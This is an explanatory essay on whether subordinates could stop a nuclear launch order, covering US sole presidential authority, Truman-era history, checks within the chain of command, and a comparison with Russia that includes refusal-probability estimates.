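# Can subordinates stop a nuclear launch order when senior officials are sycophantic or isolated?

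## What does it mean to stop a nuclear order from below?

Nuclear command and control is the people, rules and equipment through which a government decides to use nuclear weapons and launches them. Nine countries have such weapons, and in most of them one leader, or a very small group, can give the order. In the United States only the president can, a rule that specialists call sole authority. But other people have to carry out the order, which passes through a chain of command, the people and posts between the leader and the crews in missile bunkers, submarines and bombers. Staff at a command centre, in the American case normally the Pentagon's "war room", receive the order, check its source and turn it into an emergency action message, a short coded text that tells the crews what to launch and when. Somebody at each post has to act before the order goes further.

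Suppose that a president contacts the war room one night and orders a nuclear strike on North Korea. No missile is in the air and nobody has attacked. The codes confirm the president's identity, and the strike is an option in the prepared war plans. The defence secretary, appointed to replace someone who disagreed too often, agrees with the order. The general most likely to object is not on the call. Stopping the order would then fall to people lower in the chain of command.

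Mackenzie Knight-Boyle, a researcher at the Federation of American Scientists, writes in *All the King's Weapons* that a president may order a strike even if every adviser in the room objects. Advisers still matter because most of what the president knows comes from them. An abstract for CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control* says that giving one person the power to launch gives great influence to whoever informs that person. *A Sobering Duty* (Kos and Gibbons, 2025), a study of the presidents from Truman to Biden, found that presidents consulted their advisers but did not always take their advice. Sycophancy and isolation can undermine even this imperfect check. Sycophancy means telling superiors what they want to hear because agreement is rewarded or dissent is punished. Isolation can mean that a leader hears from very few people, or that an officer or crew lacks the information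 and contacts needed to judge an order. Both are probably worst in a personalist regime, where one person controls appointments and policy and no party, army or court can check that person.

### How one person came to hold the decision

*Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, a page on President and the Bomb, a website about the history of presidential control, has the most careful definition of the American rule. All authority to use nuclear weapons comes from the president, who must give some positive order, and that order can go out without anyone else's consent. The president may consult others or give commanders permission in advance to use the weapons in stated circumstances (pre-delegation), but neither practice gives anyone a veto. The definition treats defiance as a separate issue because the rule covers only who may decide, not whether others will obey.

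The rule was established after the first atomic bombs were built. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project that built them, wrote the order to use them on Japan in July 1945, and Secretary of War Henry Stimson approved it. President Harry Truman gave no written approval, and Groves later called Truman's part "one of noninterference". The United States also did not hold the decision alone, because the Quebec Agreement of 1943 required British consent before it used the bomb on a third country.

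On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves reported that another bomb would be ready in about a week. The army chief of staff, George Marshall, replied that nobody was to release it "without express authority from the President". Truman told the cabinet the same day that he had stopped the atomic bombing. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people too horrible. Japan had offered to surrender that morning, and Knight-Boyle thinks this was probably part of the reason Truman stopped the bombing.

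Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which gave custody of the weapons to a civilian commission and let the president transfer them to the armed forces "for such use as he deems necessary". The act did not specify who decides on use, but in practice the president did, because the military did not have the bombs unless he transferred them. The bombs also had no locks, so whoever held one could set it off. Truman told Defence Secretary James Forrestal in 1948 that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to use one. In an extract from his book on Truman, published by CrimeReads, the historian Alex Wellerstein notes that Truman often repeated, in arguments over military control, that he had ordered the bomb's use once and never wanted to do so again.

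Even so, it was still formally undecided who could authorise use of the bomb in May 1948, when Army Secretary Kenneth Royall raised the question and listed the Joint Chiefs of Staff, acting "on their own initiative", as one possibility. The State Department answered that the question had never officially come before it. The National Security Council settled it that September in NSC-30, a policy paper whose thirteenth paragraph leaves the decision to "the Chief Executive when he considers such decision to be required". The paper also advised against deciding beforehand whether or when to use the bomb. President and the Bomb's *NSC-30, "United States Policy on Atomic Warfare"* reports that John Hickerson, the State Department's director of European Affairs, saw a danger in this, warning that incomplete planning and information could force a president into a rash decision on "a very few hours'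 notice". A president today might have less than ten minutes to decide.

Truman's White House claimed in November 1950 that "by law" only the president could authorise use of the bomb, but *President and the Bomb* points out that there was no such law. The president's authority is now usually defended on constitutional grounds, an argument that came into use only later. The Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024), for example, traces the power to the president's role as commander in chief. Allies had no share in the decision. When the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, asked in December 1950 for a written promise of consultation, Truman offered only a "desire" to keep him informed.

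Later presidents loosened the rule and then tightened it again. Dwight Eisenhower pre-delegated authority to certain commanders in the 1950s, in case a Soviet attack left no time to reach the president. In January 1961 John F. Kennedy's adviser McGeorge Bundy warned that such a commander could "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Lyndon Johnson cut back these permissions in 1968, and the last of them seem to have ended in the early 1990s. By then, Knight-Boyle argues, the reason for sole authority had changed from restraint to speed, because a president might have to answer a surprise attack within minutes. The rule's wording hardly changed, and the Department of Defense told Congress in its *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024) that "the President remains the sole authority to direct U.S. nuclear employment".

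Truman wanted a rule that would let a president restrain generals, and that rule gives officers no means of stopping a reckless order from the president.

### Always and never

Every nuclear command system has two aims. In the words of the political scientist Giles David Arceneaux, the weapons "should always launch when ordered, but never without proper authorisation". Peter Feaver, a political scientist who once worked on the National Security Council staff, named this the always/never dilemma, because most measures that serve one aim hurt the other. For example, putting a weapon behind many locks makes it harder to steal but also easier to disable. Scott Sagan, quoted in the blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, thinks that politicians have in effect asked the military "to do the impossible". According to an essay from the Nautilus Institute, the film *Dr.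 Strangelove* shows both failures. The Soviets build a doomsday machine that fires automatically, and the Americans delegate so much authority that a deranged general can start a war. The madman is the general rather than the president, who spends the story trying to call the bombers back.

Real safeguards are designed to prevent the same threat, a launch by someone without authority. Since the 1960s engineers have fitted American weapons with permissive action links, locks that block anyone without the right code. The two-person rule requires two people to act together to take a critical step. Authentication checks that an order comes from the person entitled to give it. Some gaps took decades to close. Until 1997, according to Knight-Boyle, American submarine crews could still technically launch their missiles after losing contact with their commanders.

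All of these measures check whether an action was ordered by the leader entitled to order it. If it was, the codes arrive, the locks open and two officers turn their keys. The two-person rule does not apply to the president, although, as President and the Bomb notes, many people wrongly believe that the defence secretary must confirm the order. The Department of Defense describes its safeguards as protection against "misinformed, accidental, or unauthorized launch", and a deliberate order from a president who has the facts is none of those. The department also promises to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions, but this does not give those people any say over the decisions.

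Davis, a former senior Pentagon official, writes in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?* (2019) that a sound decision to launch has to be legitimate, rational and well informed, but that most of the effort has gone into carrying out whatever the president decides. In *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, Dumbacher sees reformers also turning to the soundness of the decision, as their attention moves from the rogue commander to the unwise first strike.

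The gap is hard to close because a lock can only test something definite, and no code can certify that an order is wise. The alternative is to give a second person a veto, but an enemy could then block retaliation by killing or cutting off that person, which would break the "always" side of the bargain. Feaver has warned in general terms of new "failure modes" that make a remedy worse than the problem. This objection is strongest when missiles are on their way and minutes count. It is much weaker in the North Korean example above, where a day's delay would do little or nothing to weaken US deterrence.

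### Four kinds of order

In September 2017, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017) said that nobody in the Defence Department, Congress or the courts can lawfully prevent nuclear use once the president has ordered it. Less than two months later, The Washington Times (2017) reported expert testimony to the Senate that the president does not have complete authority to launch a first strike without an imminent threat. The first claim is about who can overrule a president, while the second is about what a president may order, so both can be true. Much of the public argument conflates four situations that are very different for a subordinate.

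An unauthorised launch is one that the entitled leader did not order. In this case, every safeguard supports a subordinate who tries to stop it. Officers at the command centre can check the caller against codes on the "biscuit", a laminated card that the president carries. Launch crews can check much less. The military has always held the codes that make a launch order valid, according to *Loose cannons* (Blair, 2020), which draws on Blair's time as a launch officer in an underground missile post in Montana. A crew could spot a forged message, but Blair wrote that crews would not know whether the president or someone else with access to the codes had sent a valid one.

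An unlawful order comes from someone entitled to give it, but carrying it out would break domestic law or the law of armed conflict, which requires force to be necessary, to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to be proportionate. Military lawyers review the prepared strike options in advance. This makes a plainly illegal option less likely to reach the president, but it also gives everyone further down a reason to assume that any prepared option is lawful. The lawyers cannot know when or why a president will choose an option, so a few senior people have to judge whether it is lawful in the circumstances. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, which is in charge of American nuclear forces, has described resolving legal concerns "on behalf of the men and women in the nuclear operating forces", in a passage that Kos and Gibbons quote. If those senior people approve whatever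 the president wants, the crews are relying on a check that nobody made. Blair doubted that the check meant much anyway, because the target list had around 1,500 aimpoints, many hundreds of them inside large Russian and Chinese cities.

An order can also be lawful and disastrous. First use means using nuclear weapons before an enemy has, and the Congressional Research Service finds no legal barrier to it apart from the law of armed conflict. A president could choose a remote military target, satisfy the lawyers and still start a war that kills millions. Anybody in the chain of command might foresee this, but they would have no right to act on it because, as Kehler has put it, American officers have a duty to follow orders that are legal and come from competent authority. Of the four situations, this is the easiest for a subordinate to recognise, but the rules are least helpful here.

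An order based on a false alarm is a different case, because the president would not want it carried out if they knew the alarm was false. The danger is greatest with launch under attack, which means firing after sensors report incoming missiles and before they land. American systems gave false warnings several times during the Cold War. In Blair's timeline for a Russian attack, satellites detect the launch within about a minute, but ground radars don't pick up the missiles until ten to fifteen minutes in. The staff who watch both are therefore best placed to doubt the warning, while missile crews don't see the satellite or radar data. One night in 1973, Blair's crew received an order to prepare to fire. They took out the launch keys and codes and waited, not knowing that President Nixon had gone to bed and that a group of officials had raised the alert without him.

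The people who know enough to judge a launch order are rarely well placed to stop it. Those with the clearest view of the facts and the law work close to the leader, where sycophancy does its damage, while those who turn the keys see almost nothing except the message.

### Ways of stopping an order

Refusal, openly declining to carry out an order, gets most of the attention. Kos and Gibbons hold that top military officials must refuse a directive that they judge illegal. The Congressional Research Service expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and changes in the order more often than to refusal. General John Hyten, another former head of Strategic Command, has also said that senior officers would respond to an illegal order by offering the president legal alternatives. All this assumes that the president is willing to be persuaded.

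Delay means slowing an order by questions, checks or consultation, and it needs less courage than refusal. Feaver told the Senate in November 2017 that a president who wanted a strike out of the blue would need many people to cooperate, and that their questions would slow the process. At the same hearing, Kehler said that if he had been given an order that nobody had properly vetted, he would have replied "I'm not ready to proceed". When a senator asked what would happen next, he answered "I don't know exactly", according to The Hill's *Retired general says officers can refuse nuclear strike order, but process murky*. His uncertainty is worrying because he had led US Strategic Command. Delay is most useful against a false alarm, when another 15 minutes may be enough for radar to show that no missiles are coming. A president who has the facts and still wants to strike will probably want the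 same thing 15 minutes later, unless someone uses the time to change the president's mind.

A subordinate could demand that the president consult senior advisers before ordering a launch. The strength of that demand depends partly on whether consultation is required in practice, and specialists disagree about this. Kos and Gibbons describe an emergency conference with senior advisers as a practical requirement that would necessarily come before any authorisation. Blair wrote that the president may or may not consult such officials, who have no formal role in confirming an order. Nobody disputes that the law requires no consultation. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, based his place in the process on directives from the president and the defence secretary, which put him in the "chain of communication" and not in the chain of command. Presidents can rewrite their own directives,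 so although the conference is a firm habit when the military alerts the president to an attack, it is a much weaker protection when the president initiates the launch order.

Officers could also warn colleagues further down the chain, the vice president or members of Congress, but a warning helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it in time. Milley described his role to Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, in a call two days after the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. Pelosi could ask questions, but no member of Congress has the power to halt a launch.

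The last way is to remove the leader from office. The Twenty-fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, ratified in 1967, lets the vice president take over from a president who is "unable to discharge the powers and duties of his office". If the president does not step aside, the vice president and a majority of the cabinet have to declare the incapacity. They would need to meet, agree and put it in writing, while the crews might need only minutes to carry out a prepared strike. Removal can therefore prevent a later order far more easily than it can stop one already given. It also depends on the vice president and the cabinet, who in the North Korean example either agreed with the strike or were not on the call.

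## At which steps could someone halt an American launch order?

In Senate testimony that Knight-Boyle quotes, Feaver distinguishes cases in which the military wakes up the president from cases in which the president wakes up the military. If sensors report incoming missiles, officers call the White House and the president has a few minutes to answer. In the North Korean example, the president calls the military. The war room, codes and crews are the same, but no one is short of time, and the president has to explain what is going on.

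Nobody below the president has to consent to a launch order, so a subordinate can only refuse to do their part in carrying it out. That stops the order only if nobody else can do the same job, so the number of substitutes matters a great deal.

### Planning and legal review

Most of the work on a nuclear strike happens long before anyone orders it. The president issues written guidance on what the forces should achieve if deterrence fails. The defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs turn this into more detailed instructions, and military planners then pick targets and assign weapons to them. Knight-Boyle interviewed Kehler and Greg Weaver, a former deputy director for strategic stability on the Joint Staff, about this process and reports that lawyers take part throughout. The finished options go into the "black book", which a military aide carries near the president in a briefcase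 called the football. Jimmy Carter complained that the book was too dense for quick decisions, so officials shortened it. A former aide to Bill Clinton compared the shorter version to a breakfast menu.

Planners and lawyers have plenty of time, and a lawyer who objects to a target can argue for changing it without defying anyone. But they are judging a plan for a hypothetical war, and once it is in the book of prepared options, the president can choose it without consulting them again. They have more influence when the president wants something that isn't in the book. Strategic Command then has to design a new option, and lawyers there, in the defence secretary's office and on the Joint Staff have to review it, though faster than usual. According to Knight-Boyle, a new strike with a few weapons could be ready fairly quickly, but one with hundreds of weapons and entirely new objectives would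 take longer than a crisis allows. Blair (2018) estimates in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* that a prepared option takes minutes and a new one takes hours to days.

An erratic order is therefore easier to slow down if it is also unusual. This protection may be shrinking. Klippenstein (2026), in *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button*, quotes Elbridge Colby, the undersecretary of war, as saying that the Pentagon is "increasing" the president's nuclear options. Colby says the aim is to deter a nuclear contingency or respond to it effectively, but a president can order each added option without waiting for the planners. In the North Korean example, the strike was already in the plans, so the planners would have no part in the decision.

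### When the military wakes the president

Satellites that detect the heat of a rocket launch send data to three places at once: NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command in Colorado; Strategic Command in Omaha; and the Pentagon war room (the National Military Command Center). According to Blair, the warning crews have three minutes from the first reports to give a preliminary view on whether North America is under attack. They compare infrared data from satellites with radar data because a single fault is unlikely to cause the same error in both. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) calls this practice "dual phenomenology". But the radar data arrive well after the satellite data, and by then the president may already be on the phone.

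These crews rank far below the president, but they can end the process before any political leader hears about it. Kehler described to Knight-Boyle a "graduated set of activities" in which staff first bring in advisers to check the warning, then increasingly senior people, and finally the president if the threat still looks real. In a massive surprise attack, the head of Strategic Command or the officer running the war room would probably go straight to the president. In less urgent cases, the defence secretary or the chairman of the Joint Chiefs would join first and decide whether to ask for the president. Until then, someone who doubts the data can stop the process by reporting low confidence, which isn't disobedience because judging the data is their job.

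Blair thought that this filter had weakened. He wrote that even the closest calls of the Cold War did not reach the president. But with far more missile tests to track, Strategic Command had sometimes activated the procedure early to gain time, before anyone had confirmed an attack or even before a missile had left the ground. As a result, presidents had several times been alerted to threats that were still ambiguous.

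The president has very little time to decide after joining the emergency conference. According to the Congressional Research Service, a missile from Russia would take around 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the American coast about half that. Detection, phone calls and transmission use up much of this time, so some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes. Blair's estimate was six minutes or less, after a briefing that might last only 30 seconds. The head of Strategic Command gives that briefing, and the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and others can offer advice if they are on the call.

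An adviser could help most here by persuading the president to wait. Dumbacher points out that American policy allows this, because the United States could absorb an attack and still strike back with its remaining forces. Weaver thinks waiting is easier in a crisis than in a surprise attack, because the military would already have put more submarines to sea and more bombers on alert, so the president would lose fewer options if the land-based missiles were destroyed. Blair was less hopeful because officers in exercises still pressed for a quick decision, a habit known as "jamming" the president. The Congressional Research Service also reports the opposite view, that a president and advisers would be unlikely to mistake ambiguous data for an all-out attack. That is plausible when tensions are low, but less so in the middle of a war with Russia, when everyone on the call would half expect an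 attack.

An officer who refused at this stage would also have to consider that the warning might be correct. If it was, a ten-minute delay could lead to the loss of hundreds of missiles in their silos, so an officer with real doubts would do better to voice them than to refuse outright.

### When the president wakes the military

Kehler told Knight-Boyle that the process would look very similar if the president made the first call, because the order would still have to go to a command centre. With no deadline, though, the staff could ask questions and call a conference of senior officials, and he thought they probably would. As head of Strategic Command, Kehler would first have called his own operations centre to ask "Why am I being awakened by the president asking about nuclear weapons?" He would then have checked whether the circumstances were extreme and vital national interests were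 at stake, the conditions in declared American policy. If there were no "entering argument", his term for a clear reason to discuss nuclear weapons at all, he thinks whoever took the call should tell the president that they need more information. Weaver said more bluntly, "You can't just start a nuclear war because you feel like it". Kehler distinguishes asking for more information from saying no, but he adds that officers must in the end refuse an illegal order.

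Kehler and Blair both know the system from the inside, but they are predicting how other people would behave in a situation that has never arisen. Kehler found it "implausible" that officers would simply comply with an illegal order, though he conceded that it was theoretically possible. Blair feared that a president could "railroad" commanders into a first strike, because the basic procedures are the same as for retaliation and were built for speed. The order does not have to wait for answers to an officer's questions, so the two men disagree only about whether the officer on duty would keep asking after the president had said to proceed. Blair noted that a one-star officer heads the war room's operations cell, but that the senior person on duty is normally a colonel. A colonel might have to resist the president alone until someone more senior joined the call.

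The questions also work best against an order for a strike out of the blue, which Kehler calls "the most unlikely of the most unlikely scenarios". He thinks a president is much more likely to raise nuclear use during a crisis or a regional war with a nuclear-armed enemy, when there is already a reason to consider it. Weaver worries much more about a president who becomes erratic in a war, against whom he sees little protection, than about one who suddenly goes mad in peacetime.

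In the North Korean example, if the order came after months of threats and missile tests, the staff would get plausible answers to most of their questions. The president could also claim to have intelligence that North Korea was about to attack. Staff in the war room can see whether a missile is in the air, but they can't easily check a claim about what a foreign government intends to do. They would have to ask senior officials, and in the example the defence secretary already agrees with the president.

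### From the decision to the launch message

As soon as the president wants to discuss strike options, the officer in charge of the war room opens a decision conference, a call in which the president chooses an option and the staff authenticate the order. According to the Congressional Research Service, Milley told Congress that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs would take part to help authenticate the order and ensure the president was "fully informed". In Blair's account, the war room's staff listen in and start preparing the launch message as they hear where the conversation is heading. When the president names an option, they ask for the code on the biscuit, the president's identity card. The check takes a few seconds. A machine at the National Security Agency generates the code each day.

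An order could fail by accident if the president doesn't have the card. Knight-Boyle reports that Bill Clinton apparently lost his codes for months, and that the FBI recovered Ronald Reagan's codes from a hospital bin after the 1981 attempt on his life. But a president who has the card needs nothing else to prove who is giving the order.

Sources disagree about who else handles the order at this point, which affects who could stop it. Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* says that the defence secretary or another official would generally verify that the order came from the president, and that Strategic Command would then pass it to the crews. In that case, the head of Strategic Command could block the order by not passing it on. Blair wrote that the secretary does not confirm the order and that the war room sends it directly to the crews and Strategic Command at the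 same time. If so, the head of Strategic Command could object only until the conference ended, and a message cancelling the launch would almost certainly arrive too late.

Knight-Boyle, drawing on interviews with Kehler and Weaver, also says the war room broadcasts the order. This more detailed version seems more likely than the Brookings outline, although much of the procedure is secret. Even if the defence secretary normally verifies the order, the president could leave the secretary out. The default chain of command runs from the president through the defence secretary to the military commanders, but Brookings and Blair both note that the law lets the president set up a different one.

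The war room's staff are therefore probably the last people who could stop an order to all the forces at once. They have very little time, because formatting and sending the message takes about one minute in Knight-Boyle's account and a couple of minutes in Blair's. The message is about 150 characters long and includes the codes that crews need to check the order and unlock their weapons. The military holds those codes, so if the staff declined to send the message, the president would have to find another command post that would send it.

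### The missile crews

The message reaches the underground missile crews within seconds. The two officers in each crew open a safe, compare the codes in the message with those on a sealed card, enter the number of the war plan and unlock the missiles. At the set time they turn their keys together. In the Minuteman launch centre that the National Park Service describes, the switches were 12 feet apart so that one person could not turn both. Blair estimated that the crews could finish their checklist in just over a minute and that up to 400 missiles could leave their silos within five minutes of the president's order.

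Brian McKeon, a former acting under secretary of defence for policy, told the Senate hearing in November 2017 that the system is meant to spare a 23-year-old lieutenant the grave decision whether to refuse. The system also keeps the president from depending on any one lieutenant. Each squadron has 50 missiles and five crews. The Twentieth Air Force's *Mighty Ninety demonstrates weapon system reliability* explains that a crew turning its keys casts a "vote", which it can send to any number of the squadron's missiles. Votes from two different crews are enough to launch, so a single crew cannot launch by itself. Nor can a single crew block an authorised launch, because several launch centres can override one that tries, according to Air Force Global Strike Command.

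Knight-Boyle writes that a squadron's missiles would still launch if six of its ten officers refused. This is true if the six make up three whole two-person crews, since the other two crews could still cast the two votes needed to launch. But four refusals would be enough to stop the launch if each came from a different crew, because one officer's refusal blocks the crew's vote and only one crew could still vote. Seven refusals would always stop the launch, because they would have to come from at least four crews.

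A simple calculation shows how hard it is to stop the missiles this way. Suppose that each officer refuses with probability r, independently of everyone else. A crew votes only if both of its officers comply, which has probability c = (1 − r)². The squadron fails to launch if none of its five crews votes or if exactly one does:

P(squadron stopped) = (1 − c)⁵ + 5c(1 − c)⁴

The first term is the chance that no crew votes. The second is the chance that exactly one does, multiplied by five because it could be any of the five crews. The land-based force has three wings, each with three squadrons according to Nuclear Companion, a website on nuclear history. The chance of stopping all nine squadrons is the chance of stopping one, raised to the ninth power.

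| Chance that each officer refuses (r) | Chance that a crew votes (c) | Chance of stopping one squadron | Chance of stopping all nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 0.6% | practically zero |
| 30% | 49% | 20% | about 1 in 2 million |
| 50% | 25% | 63% | 1.6% |

Even if half of all launch officers refused, more than three of the nine squadrons would still launch on average, or roughly 150 missiles if the 400 are spread evenly. About 69% of officers would have to refuse for an even chance of stopping every squadron. These refusal rates are only assumptions, but surveys and experiments give some idea of how willing people are to refuse.

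The assumption of independence is unrealistic because launch officers have had the same training, receive the same message and know equally little about the reasons for it. The effect depends on who influences whom. Two officers in the same crew share a small room and can persuade each other. If partners always made the same choice, a partner's refusal would block fewer willing officers, and the chance of stopping a squadron at r = 50% would fall from 63% to 19%.

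Similar decisions across different crews would have the opposite effect on the chance of stopping everything, because the crews would then refuse together or not at all. If every officer decided alike, the chance of stopping all nine squadrons would equal r. At r = 50% it would be 50% instead of 1.6%, and at r = 10% it would be 10% instead of practically zero. Something every crew had heard about, such as public evidence that the president had lost touch with reality, could make crews decide alike. But the training that makes officers think alike teaches them to carry out valid orders, so it probably also keeps r low.

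Aircraft make it even harder for crews to stop a launch by refusing. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles*, the second authority that must concur in a launch can be an airborne command centre instead of another underground crew. A single willing crew would then be enough, and the chance of stopping a squadron at r = 50% would drop to 24%. Knight-Boyle adds that the E-6B, a Navy command aircraft, can launch the missiles itself if the underground centres are out of action. The military built that ability in case an enemy destroyed the centres, but it might work equally well if the crews inside them refused.

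### Submarines and bombers

Blair expected the United States to use submarines and bombers in a strike on North Korea. It would probably not use its land-based missiles, because they would have to fly over Russia, which might mistake them for an attack on itself. He wrote that two submarines are typically on launch-ready patrol in the Pacific and could together fire about 200 warheads roughly 15 minutes after the president's order.

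Refusal looks more effective on a submarine than in the silos. Launching reportedly takes four people: the captain, the navigation officer, the missile officer and the launch control officer. If all four must act and nobody can replace them, one refusal prevents the launch. If each refuses independently with probability r, the chance of at least one refusal is 1 − (1 − r)⁴, which is 34% at r = 10% and 94% at r = 50%. The corresponding chances of stopping both boats are 12% and 88%. These figures are probably too high, because a submarine carries other trained officers and the captain could presumably order one to take over. The four also know no more about the reasons for the order than the missile crews do.

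Blair also said that if the order came without any earlier increase in alert, the submarines would surface to confirm that it was valid, which would delay the launch. The crews would only be checking where the order came from, but the extra contact might give a command centre time to cancel it.

Bombers are much slower. In peacetime they carry no nuclear weapons, and Blair estimated that loading them takes 12 to 24 hours. Flying from the United States to the edge of enemy territory takes about another eight. Many people on an air base would see the preparations, and a new order could still turn the aircraft round, whereas nobody can recall a missile. Officials would have many hours to change the president's mind, and others would have time to intervene. A president who wanted to avoid this could choose submarines instead.

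### Replacing someone who refuses

If nobody else could do a person's job, that person alone would stop the entire order with probability r. At r = 10%, one such person in the war room would be far more likely to stop a launch than all 90 officers on duty in the nine squadrons. But if a senior official refuses, the president can look for someone else. At the 2017 hearing, a senator asked what a president could do if a commander considered an order illegal and refused to carry it out. McKeon answered that the president would probably first tell the defence secretary to order the commander to comply. If the commander still resisted, the president could replace either of them, though McKeon thought the country would by then be in a real constitutional crisis.

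If the president can try three people in turn, and each refuses with probability r, the order fails only if all three refuse, which has probability r³. At r = 50% this is 12.5%, much higher than the 1.6% for the missile crews but only a quarter of the chance with one irreplaceable person. Here too, the decisions would not be independent. Someone who knows that a respected colleague has just refused may find it easier to do the same. If the chance of refusal rose from 50% for the first person to 70% for the second and 90% for the third, the order would fail 32% of the time. But the president chooses whom to try next and would look for somebody willing. If the first two people each had a 50% chance of refusing and the third had only a 10% chance, the order would fail 2.5% of the time.

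Dismissal takes time, and a president may not need it, because several other command posts can do the war room's job. The military has these backups because an enemy would try to destroy the war room first. In his prepared statement to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2017), Kehler said the system has enough redundancy to prevent an adversary from "disconnecting" the president from the nuclear forces. Strategic Command's operations centre and the E-4B, a converted Boeing 747, both hold the necessary codes. The E-4B can send the launch order directly to the forces and trails a five-mile antenna to reach submarines. One of these aircraft is always ready to take off within minutes. The E-6B aircraft can also pass the order to missile, submarine and bomber crews.

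This redundancy seems likely to continue. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Navy's replacement for the E-6B will only relay orders to submarines, but that in December 2025 the Air Force announced a programme, Looking Glass-Next, to take over missions the E-6B now performs.

The same redundancy lets a president bypass war room officers who refuse by contacting another command post. This might not be easy, since someone would have to connect the president and the second post could ask the same questions as the first. But the staff there might not have heard the earlier conversation. If nobody told them that the war room had refused, they would see a president with the right code asking for an option that lawyers had already approved. An officer who refused would therefore need to warn the other command posts before the president reached one.

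## How many people must agree in other nuclear-armed states?

An American president can order a launch without anyone's consent, so an officer's refusal stops it only if nobody else transmits the order. If the equipment or the rules required a second top official to agree, that official's refusal could be enough. Some of the other eight nuclear-armed states may have such a requirement. Lewis and Tertrais (2019) distinguish the authority to order nuclear use from the ability to carry it out in *The Finger on the Button*, the standard comparison of all nine systems. People much lower in the chain of command have the ability, and several of them usually share it. Every nuclear-armed state except North Korea claims to have some form of two-person rule, but these rules mostly divide the ability to carry out an order and leave the authority to give one with a single leader.

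Requiring a second person's consent is most effective when the leader can't dismiss that person or bypass people lower in the chain of command. Governments keep most of their launch procedures secret, so outsiders rely on retired officials, legal texts and, for Russia, decades-old studies of the Soviet system.

### Russia's three briefcases

Under Russian military doctrine, the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons. The president, the defence minister and probably the chief of the General Staff, the country's most senior soldier, each have a briefcase called a Cheget. According to Q107's *How will Russia's chain of command work*, the briefcase has no launch button and only transmits orders to the General Staff. The orders travel over a network called Kazbek, which became fully operational in 1985. Analysts disagree about whether a president can issue an order using only one of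 the three briefcases.

Valery Yarynich, who served in the Soviet missile forces and later wrote a standard book on Russian nuclear command, held that no single person could launch. In a passage that Lewis and Tertrais quote, he wrote that the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff "together prepare the authorization". Blair's research on the late Soviet system suggests how this might work. The president and the defence minister each had to send a separate code, and the chief of the General Staff combined the two and added his own. If that is still the procedure, either the minister or the chief could block a president's order by withholding his code.

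Later writers are less sure. According to Ven Bruusgaard (2022), in *Understanding Putin's Nuclear Decision-Making*, most reporting indicates that an order needs at least two of the briefcases, including the president's. Russian Life (2025) reports that both of the other briefcases must confirm the president's authorisation. Korda (2020), in *What do Putin's constitutional changes mean for Russian nuclear launch authority?*, thinks the other two more likely serve to pass the order down, because neither the constitution nor military doctrine makes their holders nuclear decision-makers. Michael Kofman, an analyst of the Russian military, told Coffee or Die Magazine that it is unclear whether the president needs the defence minister's confirmation.

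Korda's argument is about legal authority, and he allows that the other briefcases may be necessary links in the chain. If the equipment doesn't work without them, the officials who hold them can stop an order even though they have no legal right to decide on it. So Korda and Yarynich could both be right.

The chance that a launch order fails depends heavily on how many officials must confirm it. Suppose the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each refuse independently with probability r. If the president needs only one of them, the order fails only if both refuse, with probability r². If the minister's consent is essential and the general's is not, it fails with probability r. If both must confirm, it fails with probability 1 − (1 − r)². At r = 10%, these probabilities are 1%, 10% and 19%, and at r = 50% they are 25%, 50% and 75%. But the president appoints both officials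 and can dismiss them, and a president who expected trouble would choose people who were unlikely to refuse.

The most specific evidence that the Russian president needs a second official to launch concerns a first strike. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a reference chapter that relies on a few open reports from the 1990s, describes the launch procedure. When satellites detect a launch and radars confirm it, the early-warning system sends a "missile attack" signal to the General Staff. In a surprise attack, this signal also activates Kazbek. The president then issues a preliminary command, which connects all the links of the system so that they can carry a launch order. After hearing from the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, the president decides whether to strike and sends the order to the General Staff's central command post, which transmits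 it to the forces with the codes that prove it is genuine and unlock the weapons.

Soviet designers built the system so that nobody could give a launch order without the "missile attack" signal. In a first strike there is no attack to detect, so staff at the central command post have to generate the signal by hand, on the orders of both the president and the defence minister. According to the chapter, this lets the military leadership prevent a president from deciding on a first strike alone.

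If Russia still does this, a president needs more cooperation to launch when he contacts the military first than when the military contacts him. The United States uses the same basic procedure in both cases. But it is unclear whether Russia's equipment enforces the minister's role or only a rule requires it. If it is only a rule, officers at the command post would have to insist on it while the president was telling them to proceed.

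### The General Staff and the missile crews

Whatever the minister's role, the order has to pass through the General Staff. According to Podvig (2025), this was true even in the early Soviet missile force, where the General Staff sent launch orders over the ordinary military network to crews who already had custody of armed missiles. The General Staff now holds the launch codes, and Ven Bruusgaard writes that it would need to accept an order as valid before sending it on. This step only authenticates the order, but it gives the officers responsible a chance to stall. They face the same difficulty as Pentagon war room staff, because Russia's reserve command centres can also send the order.

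Officers who hold all the codes might also launch without the president. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*, an undated page based on sources from the 1990s, says that the General Staff can start a missile attack "with or without the permission of political authorities". Testimony from the time of the 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev is mixed. In evidence translated by Tsypkin (2004) in *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"*, Colonel Viktor Boldyrev, whose division of the General Staff served the president's terminal, told prosecutors that disconnecting the terminal disabled the whole command system. But Yuri Maslyukov, who supervised the Soviet defence industry, said that the General Staff could launch a retaliatory strike without the president's authorisation. Both men could be right if the General Staff can act alone only in retaliation, after an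 enemy has killed or cut off the president.

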